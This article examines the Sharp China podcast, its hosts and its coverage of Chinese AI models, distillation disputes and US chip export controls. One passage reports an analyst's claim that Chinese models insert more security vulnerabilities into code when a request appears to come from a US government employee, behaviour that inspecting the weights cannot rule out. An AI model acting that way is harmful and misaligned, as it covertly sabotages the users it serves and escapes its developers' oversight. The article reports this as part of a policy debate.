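# The Sharp China podcast and its coverage of Chinese AI

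## What is Sharp China, and how does it work?

*Sharp China* is a weekly podcast about the politics, economy, foreign relations and technology of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Andrew Sharp, a former sportswriter, hosts it and asks the questions. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, answers most of them. The show began in October 2022 as a joint production of Sinocism and Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the business of technology. It is still running, with an episode listed for December 3, 2026 (Stratechery, 2026). Chinese AI and the chips it depends on come up often, usually as one topic among several.

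Bishop supplies the show's expertise on China. When Thompson announced the show, he introduced Bishop as an entrepreneur and former media executive who had lived and worked in China for more than a decade. Bishop co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in the late 1990s and later wrote a China column for the *New York Times* and a weekly China newsletter for Axios. He founded his own newsletter, Sinocism, in 2012, left Beijing in 2015 and has lived in Washington since. Sinocism has thousands of paying subscribers, according to the Lowy Institute's profile *Bill Bishop*.

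He also reads Chinese fluently, which matters because much of what outsiders know about the PRC leadership comes from official texts, such as communiqués from Party meetings and "readouts," a government's own summaries of calls or visits. The hosts spend a lot of time parsing these texts. Another reason Thompson wanted Bishop on a podcast was that he found the newsletter essential but had always hoped for "more of Bishop's opinions on the news."

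According to *About Andrew Sharp*, Sharp worked at SB Nation, Grantland and ESPN before covering professional basketball for *Sports Illustrated* for four years. He studied law at Georgetown while at the magazine, practiced for two years in Washington and joined Stratechery in 2022. Because he came to the subject of China late, he asks roughly what a well-read non-specialist would ask, but he also argues his own positions on the show and in Sharp Text, a column he started in October 2025. He says he owns no individual stocks. He also discloses that family members have invested in a critical-minerals business and that he has advised them on geopolitics and strategy. This disclosure is relevant because the show often discusses rare earths.

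### Launch

In September 2022, Thompson (2022) expanded the Stratechery subscription into a bundle called Stratechery Plus and launched *Sharp Tech*, a technology podcast he co-hosts with Sharp. *Sharp China* was the next addition, and the first in which Thompson does not regularly take part.

Subscribers to the two newsletters got Sharp and Bishop's *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* first. A directory listing dates the first episode to October 27, 2022, and the second to the next day. One of Stratechery's last posts that month was a notice to subscribers (Stratechery, 2022). Thompson announced the show publicly on or about November 4, writing that it had "launched in beta last week," and opened the newest episode, on China's zero-COVID policy, to everyone. The directory dates that episode to November 4.

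Sharp China has covered chips since its first episode, *Early Takeaways from Party Congress and Implications of the Chip Ban*. The 57-minute episode discussed the Communist Party's 20th congress and that month's new US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and only specialized chips, above all those made by the American company Nvidia, do them fast enough to be practical. Running the finished model for millions of users takes more of these chips. A country that cannot buy or make them in large numbers can train fewer large models and serve fewer users.

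### Format, price and feeds

A full episode lasts about an hour. The twelve episodes from late September to mid-December 2025 in Bishop's archive on the Sinocism site run from 46 to 69 minutes (Bishop, 2025), and the twelve he posted between August 20 and November 20, 2026 run from 58 to 74 (Bishop, 2026). The hosts discuss three or four news topics in turn and often finish with something lighter or a listener's email. They skip some weeks, mostly around the winter holidays and in August, when China's leaders retreat to the seaside town of Beidaihe.

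The show rarely has guests. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, joined for an hour in June 2024, according to a listing of Sharp and Bishop's *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* from that period. The same listing includes a 17-minute bonus episode from December 18, 2024, which the hosts recorded because the Supreme Court had agreed, hours after that week's regular show, to hear TikTok's appeal.

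Thompson occasionally joins the regular hosts for crossovers with *Sharp Tech*. All three men recorded the first on November 15, 2023, the day Xi Jinping met President Biden near San Francisco. Bishop released the full hour free in *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*, with a link to a transcript. The second, in February 2025, includes an "extended debate on the chip ban" between Thompson and Bishop, according to the notes in Sinocism's *Sharp China*, but non-subscribers get only the first 16 minutes. Thompson speaks for himself in these episodes, not for the regular hosts.

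Listeners can get every full episode through a private feed by subscribing to either Sinocism or Stratechery Plus. Sinocism costs $20 a month or $218 a year, with 70% off for students, according to its *Get smarter about China*. Stratechery Plus cost $12 a month or $120 a year when Thompson introduced it in 2022.

Listeners who don't pay get previews and an occasional complete episode. The early previews were very short. Sinocism's *Preview* of the zero-COVID episode, for example, lasts two minutes and 20 seconds. Recent ones mostly run from 8 to 18 minutes. The complete free episodes follow a loose pattern that neither newsletter advertises. The first regular episode of every month was free and full length from September 2024 to March 2025, from January to June 2026, and again that autumn. Whether an episode is free therefore seems to depend more on its date than its subject, and episodes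 about news that breaks late in a month tend to be paywalled. The hosts' first reactions to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that alarmed American investors in January 2025, came out on January 30 with a ten-minute preview, and their follow-up a week later was free.

Episode counts for the podcast vary by source. One directory lists 106, and Apple's page for *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* lists 134. In June 2026, the directory Play Podcasts listed 155 for Sharp and Bishop's *Sharp China Podcast*, including 44 from 2025. At the 2025 rate, that total would have grown to about 175 by early December 2026. The counts differ mainly because the two partners run separate public feeds, which directories copy at different times. Sinocism also keeps the 2023 crossover in another section of its site, under "Sinocism Live."

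Play Podcasts also lists a median length of 14 minutes, but most items in that feed are previews, so full episodes are longer. The feed contains about 70 hours of audio in total. If full episodes average an hour, the public can hear a little under half of what the hosts have recorded.

The same episode can also have different titles and dates on the two routes. On a Wednesday evening in November 2026, the hosts recorded a reaction to reports that Nvidia's board was about to remove its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stratechery lists the episode under November 11 as "Jensen Huang Likely Out at Nvidia," while Sinocism lists it under November 12 as "The Jensen Firestorm."

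### One episode: August 20, 2025

The free episode of August 20, 2025 shows roughly how an AI story fits into the hour. It lasted 68 minutes and was the first after the summer break. The notes to Bishop's *Sharp China* episode list Nvidia first, because a lot had happened while the hosts were away. China's internet regulator had summoned the company on July 31 over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within US limits. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoors. There were also reports that the regulator had warned Chinese companies against using the H20, and news that Washington would license sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

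The notes under that heading list Huang's lobbying, criticism of the 15% charge, Beijing's motives and what Washington might do next. These topics concern governments and a company's dealings with them. The notes don't list how the H20 works or what Chinese laboratories would do with it, although these topics may well have come up.

The hosts then discussed Beijing's promise of more support for real estate and the Shanghai stock index's ten-year high. In the last part, they covered reports that Liu Jianchao, a senior diplomat, was under investigation and that the banker Bao Fan had left detention after two years. They also discussed how India and China were mending relations under pressure from US tariffs, and a listener's question about whether Labubu, the Chinese toy craze, counted as soft power.

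Six of the 15 items on the reading list concern chips or AI. One is a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company had tried to use Chinese chips; another is a Reuters exclusive about trackers that US authorities had hidden in chip shipments. Three of the 15 are back issues of Sinocism, and the rest come from English-language outlets such as Bloomberg, Nikkei and the *Hindustan Times*. Listeners therefore get Chinese-language material mainly through Bishop, in his newsletter or on the air, and those who cannot read Chinese have to take much of his interpretation on trust.

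### What an outsider can check

A complete free episode is the best evidence of what either host thinks, because the listener hears who made a claim, how firmly, and whether the other host agreed. But the episodes are conversations, often recorded within hours of the news, and the hosts may no longer believe a guess they made two months earlier.

Previews are just as reliable for the minutes they cover, but they cover only the start of the show, and AI often comes near the end. The notes for the January 29, 2026 episode place the approval of the first Chinese purchases of a more powerful Nvidia chip "at the end," after a long discussion of purges in the army, and the preview lasts 11 minutes. Two weeks later, the propaganda value of AI models also came at the end. Non-subscribers hear paid discussions of AI mainly when the hosts open with the subject, as they did in March 2026 with the Chinese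 craze for the AI agent OpenClaw.

Nearly every episode, free or paid, has show notes, which show what the hosts planned to cover and what they thought worth reading, but rarely what they concluded. A phrase like "questions about the motivation in Beijing" is compatible with any answer. The wording occasionally indicates a view, as in the March 5, 2026 notes, which include "why a Beijing visit from Donald Trump remains likely," but those notes omit the reasons and don't identify which host gave them. The reading lists are also limited evidence of what the hosts thought when an episode came out. The August 2025 list includes an older Sinocism issue in whose title Bishop called an April meeting of Party leaders on AI "bad news for Nvidia," but his view may have changed over the four months between the meeting and the episode.

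Stratechery's weekly summaries fill some of the gap, especially for paid episodes. In the last week of August 2025, the title of the *Sharp China* episode on Sinocism mentioned Nvidia's chips only with the words "H-20s on Ice." In that week's Stratechery summary by Thompson and Sharp, Sharp gave two competing explanations for Beijing's conduct and added that there were "no firm answers for the time being." He wrote that he and Bishop had "discussed various Nvidia theories," but didn't say which of them favored which. Other summaries make it clearer who held which view. In October 2025, Sharp reported that Bishop had explained why markets might be wrong to expect President Trump to back down in the trade war, then separately gave his own opinion that Xi had overreached.

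A summary like that is good evidence of Sharp's view and decent secondhand evidence of Bishop's, but it condenses an hour of conversation into a paragraph. Thompson writes some of the entries, so readers should check the initials after each one before attributing it to anyone.

Both hosts also publish their own views elsewhere, Sharp in his column and Bishop in his newsletter, where even paid issues usually open with some free text. In *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, Bishop (2025) quoted Nvidia's statement that it had sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter, then asked readers whether they knew who the unnamed buyer outside China was. Such writing shows what Bishop believed or wanted to know at the time. It doesn't prove that he said the same on the podcast, though it would be odd if he often said the opposite.

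Interviews with other outlets are useful for the same reason, but many circulate as machine transcripts. In a transcript of TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), a half-hour conversation between Bishop and the hosts of a technology talk show, Sinocism appears as "Cymasism" and DeepSeek as "deep sea." A list of "insights" above the transcript, some of them about chip controls and AI, doesn't identify who said them. Only the lines in the transcript that are clearly Bishop's can be attributed to him.

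## What has the podcast said about DeepSeek and the Chinese models that followed?

The hosts published their first reactions to DeepSeek on January 30, 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday. Ten days earlier the company had released R1, a "reasoning" model, which does better on mathematics and code by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Until then, Ben Thompson wrote, OpenAI's o1 had "stood alone as the only reasoning model on the market" (quoted in Gruber 2025). R1 performed about as well and cost far less to use, and anyone could download it. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value because investors doubted that advanced AI would need so many expensive chips, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The shares regained about 9% the next day.

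The notes to Bishop's episode *Happy Lunar New Year and A Few Thoughts on DeepSeek* list the company's origins, OpenAI's complaint about distillation, DeepSeek's future in China, Washington's likely response and the "dizzying spectrum of reactions" online. Most of the episode is paywalled. Bishop had discussed many of the same topics in his newsletter three days earlier, and that issue is the best public guide to his views that week.

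Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade, in 2015. He started DeepSeek in July 2023 and had taken no outside funding, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China*. He had also been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, as Stanford FSI recounts, so the company had more resources than many headlines implied.

Much of the panic came from a training cost of about $5.5 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek*, complained that people took this figure for the whole cost of creating R1, when it covered only the computing time for one training run of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. Bishop (2025), in *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call*, also thought DeepSeek had spent a lot more. He called the market's reaction "overblown," though he added that he doesn't give investment advice.

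According to the news article *Flying high*, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models, which means training on their outputs. People have made the same accusation about almost every strong Chinese model since.

Liang met Premier Li Qiang on January 20 at a symposium to collect opinions on the draft Government Work Report, which the premier delivers each March, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang* (2025). The state television report, translated by Geopolitechs in *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*, lists Liang among guests from education, culture, health and sports. The invitation showed that the leadership had noticed him, but the meeting wasn't about DeepSeek. Bishop highlighted a *Wall Street Journal* report that Liang had told Li that US chip restrictions were still a bottleneck.

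Bishop left open whether the U.S. export controls had failed or had been too weak. He wrote that DeepSeek now had "a massive target on its back," and that a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China wouldn't surprise him. Washington blocked those sales for a time that spring.

The follow-up on February 6 was the show's 100th episode and lasted 66 minutes. DeepSeek came last, after tariffs, the Panama Canal, and Google's and Apple's troubles in China. The notes to Bishop's *The Tariff Tit-for-Tat Begins; The PRC and the Panama Canal* list "a few more thoughts on DeepSeek as Congress reacts" and as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gets a new leader. The reading list includes a *Washington Post* story on senators who wanted tougher chip controls and a Reuters report on research by the firm Graphika, which found that Chinese state-linked accounts had hyped DeepSeek's launch before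 the stock rout. The notes don't include either host's views on this, but the audio is publicly available.

### Stratechery's view of DeepSeek

Thompson's *DeepSeek FAQ* (2025) gives Stratechery's view, not the podcast's. Its most interesting argument is about the H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US rules. DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to managing communication between chips. Nvidia's standard programming tools don't allow this, so the engineers wrote in a much lower-level language. Thompson called it an "insane level of optimization" that made sense only for someone stuck with H800s. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek did not secretly train these models on H100s, though it doesn't show what the company used later. Thompson also expected DeepSeek's success to bring "a further unleashing of Chinese innovation," as NBC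 Bay Area quoted him.

Sharp wrote about DeepSeek in Stratechery's summary of the week. Several commentators had called R1 a "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Sharp thought the shock was probably a healthy corrective to American complacency. One obvious difference, he wrote, was that DeepSeek had published most of its work, as if the Russians had reached space and then "explained in great detail how they got there."

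The notes to that week's episode of Sharp Tech include the phrase "why the heightened scrutiny looks like a coping mechanism," without attribution. This is in slight tension with Bishop's doubts about the cost, but the two are compatible, because DeepSeek's engineering could be excellent even if the popular $6 million figure is badly misleading.

### Waiting for the next DeepSeek

By March 2026 DeepSeek still hadn't released its widely expected next model. The free episode of March 5 covered the war in Iran and China's annual legislative session before it got to AI. Bishop (2026), describing the episode in *Two sessions; Iran; Another UK spy case; Qwen* on the day it was recorded, mentioned Iran and the legislature but not AI. But the notes to Sinocism's *All Eyes on Iran* (2026) list three AI topics: an "exodus" at Alibaba, the long wait for DeepSeek's next model, and American laboratories'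 alarm about distillation.

Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, left less than a week after the release of Qwen 3.5, and several core members followed, according to the machine-made digest Observatory Agent Phenomenology (2026). Alibaba's chief executive formed an emergency task force. In January, Lin had told a forum in Beijing that Chinese laboratories were unlikely to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic with fundamental breakthroughs in the next few years, a more pessimistic view than many Americans held at the time.

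The reading list for the other two topics includes Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* and a report in which a US official says DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban. If the official is right, Thompson's inference from the H800 code no longer describes how the company works.

The new model, V4, arrived in April and ran on Huawei processors, according to the newsletter Memorandum (2026). Sharp and Bishop titled the last part of their April 9 episode "Mythos, DeepSeek, and a Token Crunch." Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and a crunch means customers want more of them than available chips can produce. It isn't clear from the title whose crunch the hosts meant, but the shortage in China was severe. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*,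 written after a ten-day tour of Chinese laboratories that spring, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry. That supports Bishop's judgment of January 2025, since DeepSeek's efficiency had not left anyone in China with spare chips.

### Kimi K3 and "DeepSeek 2.0"

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier."

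The hosts led that month's episode with it. The notes to Sinocism's *Kimi Madness; Xi's AI Vision and US Questions* mention "DeepSeek 2.0 concerns" but attribute them to investors and policymakers, so the phrase isn't evidence that Sharp or Bishop shared the alarm. The notes also list steps Washington could take to slow Chinese progress and reasons the Trump administration might be reluctant to take them. They refer to "the incoherent U.S. approach to the open source AI ecosystem" and describe China's messaging as "coherent." It isn't clear which host chose the adjectives, but Bishop at least seems to agree with them, since he wrote in his newsletter in September that American "incoherence around AI regulation" helped the PRC present itself as the more responsible power.

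The open-source question was pressing because American companies were already using Chinese models heavily. Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in the week of K3's release, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Price was a large part of the reason. Gordon's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) described Chinese models as competitive on capability and "far superior on price." K3 fits this description poorly because it is too big for an ordinary computer, and Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

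That comparison comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Froman (2026) interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. McGuire wants the Commerce Department to stop American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies and to stop American cloud providers from hosting their models. He argues that Chinese models will write a growing share of the code that American companies run, and there is evidence that these models insert more vulnerabilities when a request appears to come from a US government employee. A company could try to train this behavior out of an open-weight model, but it couldn't confirm by inspecting the weights that it had succeeded. Nobody can fully inspect an American model that way either, so McGuire's case depends on how much one distrusts the developer.

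On the other side, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such restrictions would push innovation offshore and leave the field to China. Anthropic didn't sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. McGuire thinks the two camps are partly arguing past each other, because nobody in Washington was then pushing to ban open-weight models as such. Several signatories also have money at stake. On its *DeepSeek* topic page, Stratechery describes Microsoft as "very incentivized to use Chinese models."

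### The dispute over distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it a very large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second, weaker model to predict those answers token by token. Language models ordinarily learn the same way, from text usually written by people. Each training step adjusts the weaker model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the stronger model's answer. The developer needs only access to the stronger model's chat service, not its parameters.

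McGuire says a distillation "attack" involves hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. He says it lets a company skip a significant part, but not all, of a very expensive training process. The developer still needs chips to finish training and to serve the model. American laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. They object to competitors doing it without permission, and they worry that nobody will spend billions on a model that others can copy for almost nothing.

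The American accusations grew more official. By the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, three major US developers had reported attacks. The White House issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation," which Fudan University describes as a sign of domestic pressure for tighter controls. After K3 came out, the White House accused Moonshot of using illicitly obtained data, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice "IP theft." On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

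China's commerce ministry replied the next day, and Bishop (2026) quoted the reply at length in *Deflation over for now; MOFCOM responds to US distillation advisory*. The ministry said the charge had "neither a factual nor a legal basis." It called distillation a common practice and said that American laboratories' own reports disclosed "extensive distillation of Chinese models." It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a monopoly and called the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair terms. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

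The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the complaint about permission. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most control over what others do with them, so distilling an open Chinese model is not quite the same as querying a closed American one against its owner's terms. The ministry has more of a point about the law, since breaking a user agreement is primarily a breach of contract, and "theft" is a much stronger claim.

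The public evidence that distillation happened is suggestive. McGuire says K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, and its prose resembles Claude's. Some of that might come from the many Claude conversations posted online. Better evidence came in November, after American companies had improved their safeguards. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because of those safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.ai had been counting on distillation, since blocking it would not otherwise have delayed the model.

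The podcast discussed "Distillation and Data Security" on September 16, a week after the ministry's statement. Bishop's newsletter on the exchange is the closest public evidence of his view. He described the ministry's argument in detail without saying who was right, and concluded that expectations for US-China talks on AI "should be low," partly because of the advisory and the response to it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

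One segment of the November 20 episode was titled "Profound Anxiety for Chinese AI." The title doesn't make clear who was anxious or about what, but Chinese developers had reasons to be. A US rule restricting their use of American chips in overseas data centers had taken effect the day before, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that month that they were under pressure from both Washington and their American rivals. Six days after the episode, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

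Estimates of the gap vary a lot. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) said in the spring that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. After K3 came out, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) also described the gap as much smaller than people had thought, while McGuire put it at six to eight months. A joint US-UK government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

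The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different things. The government figure covered only hacking, and a model can be closer to the frontier at other work. Comparing Chinese models with public American ones also makes the gap look somewhat smaller, because the leading American companies hold back their most advanced systems. But none of these figures supports the idea, common after both R1 and K3, that China had already caught up.

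They don't show a collapse either, although all of them predate November's restrictions. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models might eventually fall up to nine months behind. Developers use chips and distilled data months before they release a model, so the full effect of the restrictions will take time to appear. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, but its delayed flagship may not arrive until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

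## Where do the hosts stand on US chip export controls?

Bishop argued in August 2025 that selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China was a mistake. Sharp has faulted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for putting his own judgment above the US government's, but has published less about which chips the government should block. The main case for selling comes from Ben Thompson, who isn't a regular host but has debated Bishop on the show.

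### The rules and the episodes about them

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it both computed very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling, which is how DeepSeek got H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the second condition. The main test now multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, far above the limit of 4,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion and scores about 2,400. Some chips face a lower limit, depending on their size, but the H20 is just under that too. It also has a lot of fast memory, so it runs trained models better than its score suggests.

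Thompson, Bishop and Sharp recorded their first crossover on the chip ban a month after that change. Thompson was not yet a clear opponent of the controls. Stratechery's summary of his first article on them, from 2022, calls them logical but says they made the status quo "more fragile." In September 2023, Huawei surprised Washington with a phone containing an advanced Chinese-made chip. *SMIC*, a page that collects Thompson's pieces on the Chinese chipmaker, includes his advice at the time that the US not overreact. A month later he wrote about what the ban would need to succeed.

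The hosts discussed loopholes in the controls on October 30, 2024. That month, researchers had found parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors, which US rules should have prevented. On December 4 the hosts discussed the Biden administration's last big package aimed at China, which blacklisted about 140 more companies and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In January the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Thompson thought the motivation made sense but found the precedent "worrisome." The Trump administration scrapped the system in May.

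The Trump administration had already gone further than Biden by restricting the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory, Fortune (2025) reported. Bishop's notes for that month's episode mention the restriction alongside Huang's trip to Beijing to appear with He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's trade talks.

In May the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably made them with US technology it had no license to use. The notes to Bishop's episode mention "caustic responses" from the PRC, including citations of the "Geneva Consensus," the trade truce the two governments had reached days earlier.

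Washington reversed itself on the H20 in July. The notes Bishop posted describe "a win-win deal for Nvidia and the PRC" and raise the question of whether more rollbacks would follow as Beijing used its control of rare earths for leverage. In August the administration began licensing H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

These notes don't show which host held which view. Bishop gave his own view in an interview on the talk show TBPN on August 15, five days before the free episode on Nvidia. According to TBPN's written summary, *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), he blamed the reversal on Huang's direct access to Trump and to the White House adviser David Sacks. Bishop said the usual national security review hadn't taken place, partly because the administration had fired the staff who worked on export controls.

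### Thompson against Bishop

Thompson and Bishop debated the controls on February 19, 2025, according to Metacast's listing, but most of the debate is available only to subscribers. The notes to Bishop's episode list the ban's long-term consequences and "whether or not a course correction is possible" as topics. Thompson published his case in an essay six days later, and Bishop explained much of his in the August interview. The essay and interview show how each would answer the other, though not what they said in the debate.

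Thompson's argument starts from Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A war that stopped its factories would cripple the American AI industry, but China would lose much less because the controls cut it off from those chips. Thompson would therefore let China's AI industry grow on chips from Taiwan, until the Chinese are "just as dependent on Taiwan as we are," in the words of his colleague Daman Rangoola. He would also tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the description of Sharp Tech's *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness, Policy Recommendations and a Changing World* (2025), an episode in which he and Sharp went through the objections. China could then buy advanced chips but would struggle to make them.

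Bishop doubts that Beijing would let itself become dependent on American technology. He pointed out that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China must build its own AI technology from the chips up. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek might well prefer Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, but the Party can overrule them. Selling H20s would therefore keep Chinese laboratories competitive while Huawei caught up, and Nvidia would lose the market anyway. TBPN's summary quotes him as calling Nvidia's claim that sales keep China on American technology "fundamentally naive." That claim overlaps with Thompson's argument but leaves out Taiwan.

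Nvidia's sales in China partly support each of them. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, yet Chinese companies kept buying American chips while they could get good ones, which supports Thompson's view. But Nvidia's share was still zero two months after Washington began licensing the H20, because Beijing had told companies to avoid it. So by 2025, lifting a ban was not enough to make Chinese companies depend on American chips again.

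Thompson could reply that the controls created this distrust. Even if they did, it may be too late to undo it. Gregory Allen, a chip-policy analyst whom Thompson interviewed in December 2024, argued that the US "needs to accept it already declared silicon war." If Allen is right, selling now gives China the chips without making it rely on them. Thompson didn't claim to be sure. In the week of his essay, he wrote that ending the ban "might be a mistake" and hoped that people who wanted more controls would realize they might be wrong too. In a later interview, transcribed by the site StationLM, he objected to "being absolutist about the chip issue."

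They also disagree about how much the controls hold China back. Bishop thinks that American chips help Chinese laboratories close the gap. Thompson seems to accept that, since a stronger Chinese AI industry is part of his plan, but he doubts the gap will last. In *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), a digest of Stratechery's week that November, he returned to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supercomputer that links 384 Ascend chips. It takes up far more space and electricity than Nvidia's equivalent and breaks down more easily, and he wrote that nobody with a choice would buy it. China lacks that choice but has plenty of power. Thompson wrote that its advantage may be "insurmountable" once it also learns to make leading-edge chips.

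That may happen eventually, but cheap electricity hasn't yet made up for the missing chips, given how short of computing power Chinese developers were in 2026.

Much of the dispute is over whether to worry more about what China could do with better AI in the next few years, as Bishop does, or about a war over Taiwan, as Thompson does. Selling chips could speed up Chinese AI, as Bishop fears, and also give Beijing more to lose from a war, as Thompson argues. Thompson's case is weakest where it assumes that chips would weigh heavily in a decision to attack. The Party claimed Taiwan long before Nvidia existed, and a leader willing to risk war with the United States might also be willing to lose his chip supply.

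### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the US government 25% of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. According to a Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, the H200's performance on large models is more than six times the H20's, which is close to the ratio of their official scores.

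Thompson approved. He wrote in Stratechery's *Trade* that the administration had "effectively unwound the Biden era chip controls" and returned to longstanding US policy. He probably meant the practice before 2022, when Washington was content to keep China a couple of generations behind. Some analysts objected on more practical grounds, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, because making H200s for China could use up factory capacity that Nvidia needed for American customers.

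The podcast covered the news on December 10. The notes to Bishop's episode refer to "dubious claims" in Trump's post and to "searching for arguments in support of this policy change." These phrases are unattributed, but at least one host was evidently unimpressed. The notes also mention waiting for Beijing's response and the question of how many American chips it would let Chinese companies buy. That question implies that Beijing would ration the chips rather than leave the decision to the companies, though it isn't a forecast.

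The assumption was correct. Chinese customs blocked H200s in January 2026, and Beijing approved a first batch of purchases late that month. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Beijing was also considering a quota that would tie every H200 order to purchases of domestic chips. By early February there was also a delay on the American side, where the State Department was pushing for tighter rules and a national security review before customers got their licenses. Alibaba went ahead with its own high-end AI chip.

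Bishop told TBPN in August that he thought Chinese officials really did want to end the country's dependence on American chips, even if that slowed its laboratories for a while. Beijing was then discouraging purchases of the H20 and alleging that it contained backdoors, and one theory was that officials were bargaining for a better chip. The blocking of the H200 at the border supports Bishop's view, because the H200 was a better chip and officials had little reason to block it if they had only been holding out for one.

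Bishop's explanation therefore fits events better than the bargaining theory, but it doesn't fully explain the first batch. Beijing seems to have wanted as few American chips as its laboratories could manage with, rather than none. Xiang, a Chinese commentator, had predicted roughly this in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, writing that China would allow "only a tiny amount of imports." His main reason was that Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next. The State Department's review was soon a good example of this risk.

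American officials had also made it harder to keep China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked about getting China "addicted" to them, which gave its government an obvious reason to buy fewer. StationLM lists the remark among the subjects of a Bishop interview from early 2026.

### Smuggling and overseas data centers

Another reason for the muted reaction, according to Chinese commentary on the H200, was that China's best laboratories were already training on Nvidia's top chips through cloud providers. Others were getting restricted chips illegally. So the controls had never cut China off as completely as the term "chip ban" implies, and some of the dependence that Thompson wanted already existed.

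The first big smuggling case on the show involved Super Micro, an American company that builds servers for AI data centers. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other people connected to the company. Prosecutors allege that they sold servers containing Nvidia chips to a Southeast Asian company and coordinated their shipment on to China. The servers were worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The indictment didn't name Super Micro. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argued that Washington could not leave enforcement to the industry.

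Sharp and Bishop opened their March 25 episode, "A Giant Mess with Super Micro," with the case. The notes Bishop posted mention "incredible details from the indictment," options for enforcement, and calls from both parties for action on Nvidia's exports to China and Southeast Asia. Non-subscribers can hear a fair amount of this discussion in the 18-minute free preview.

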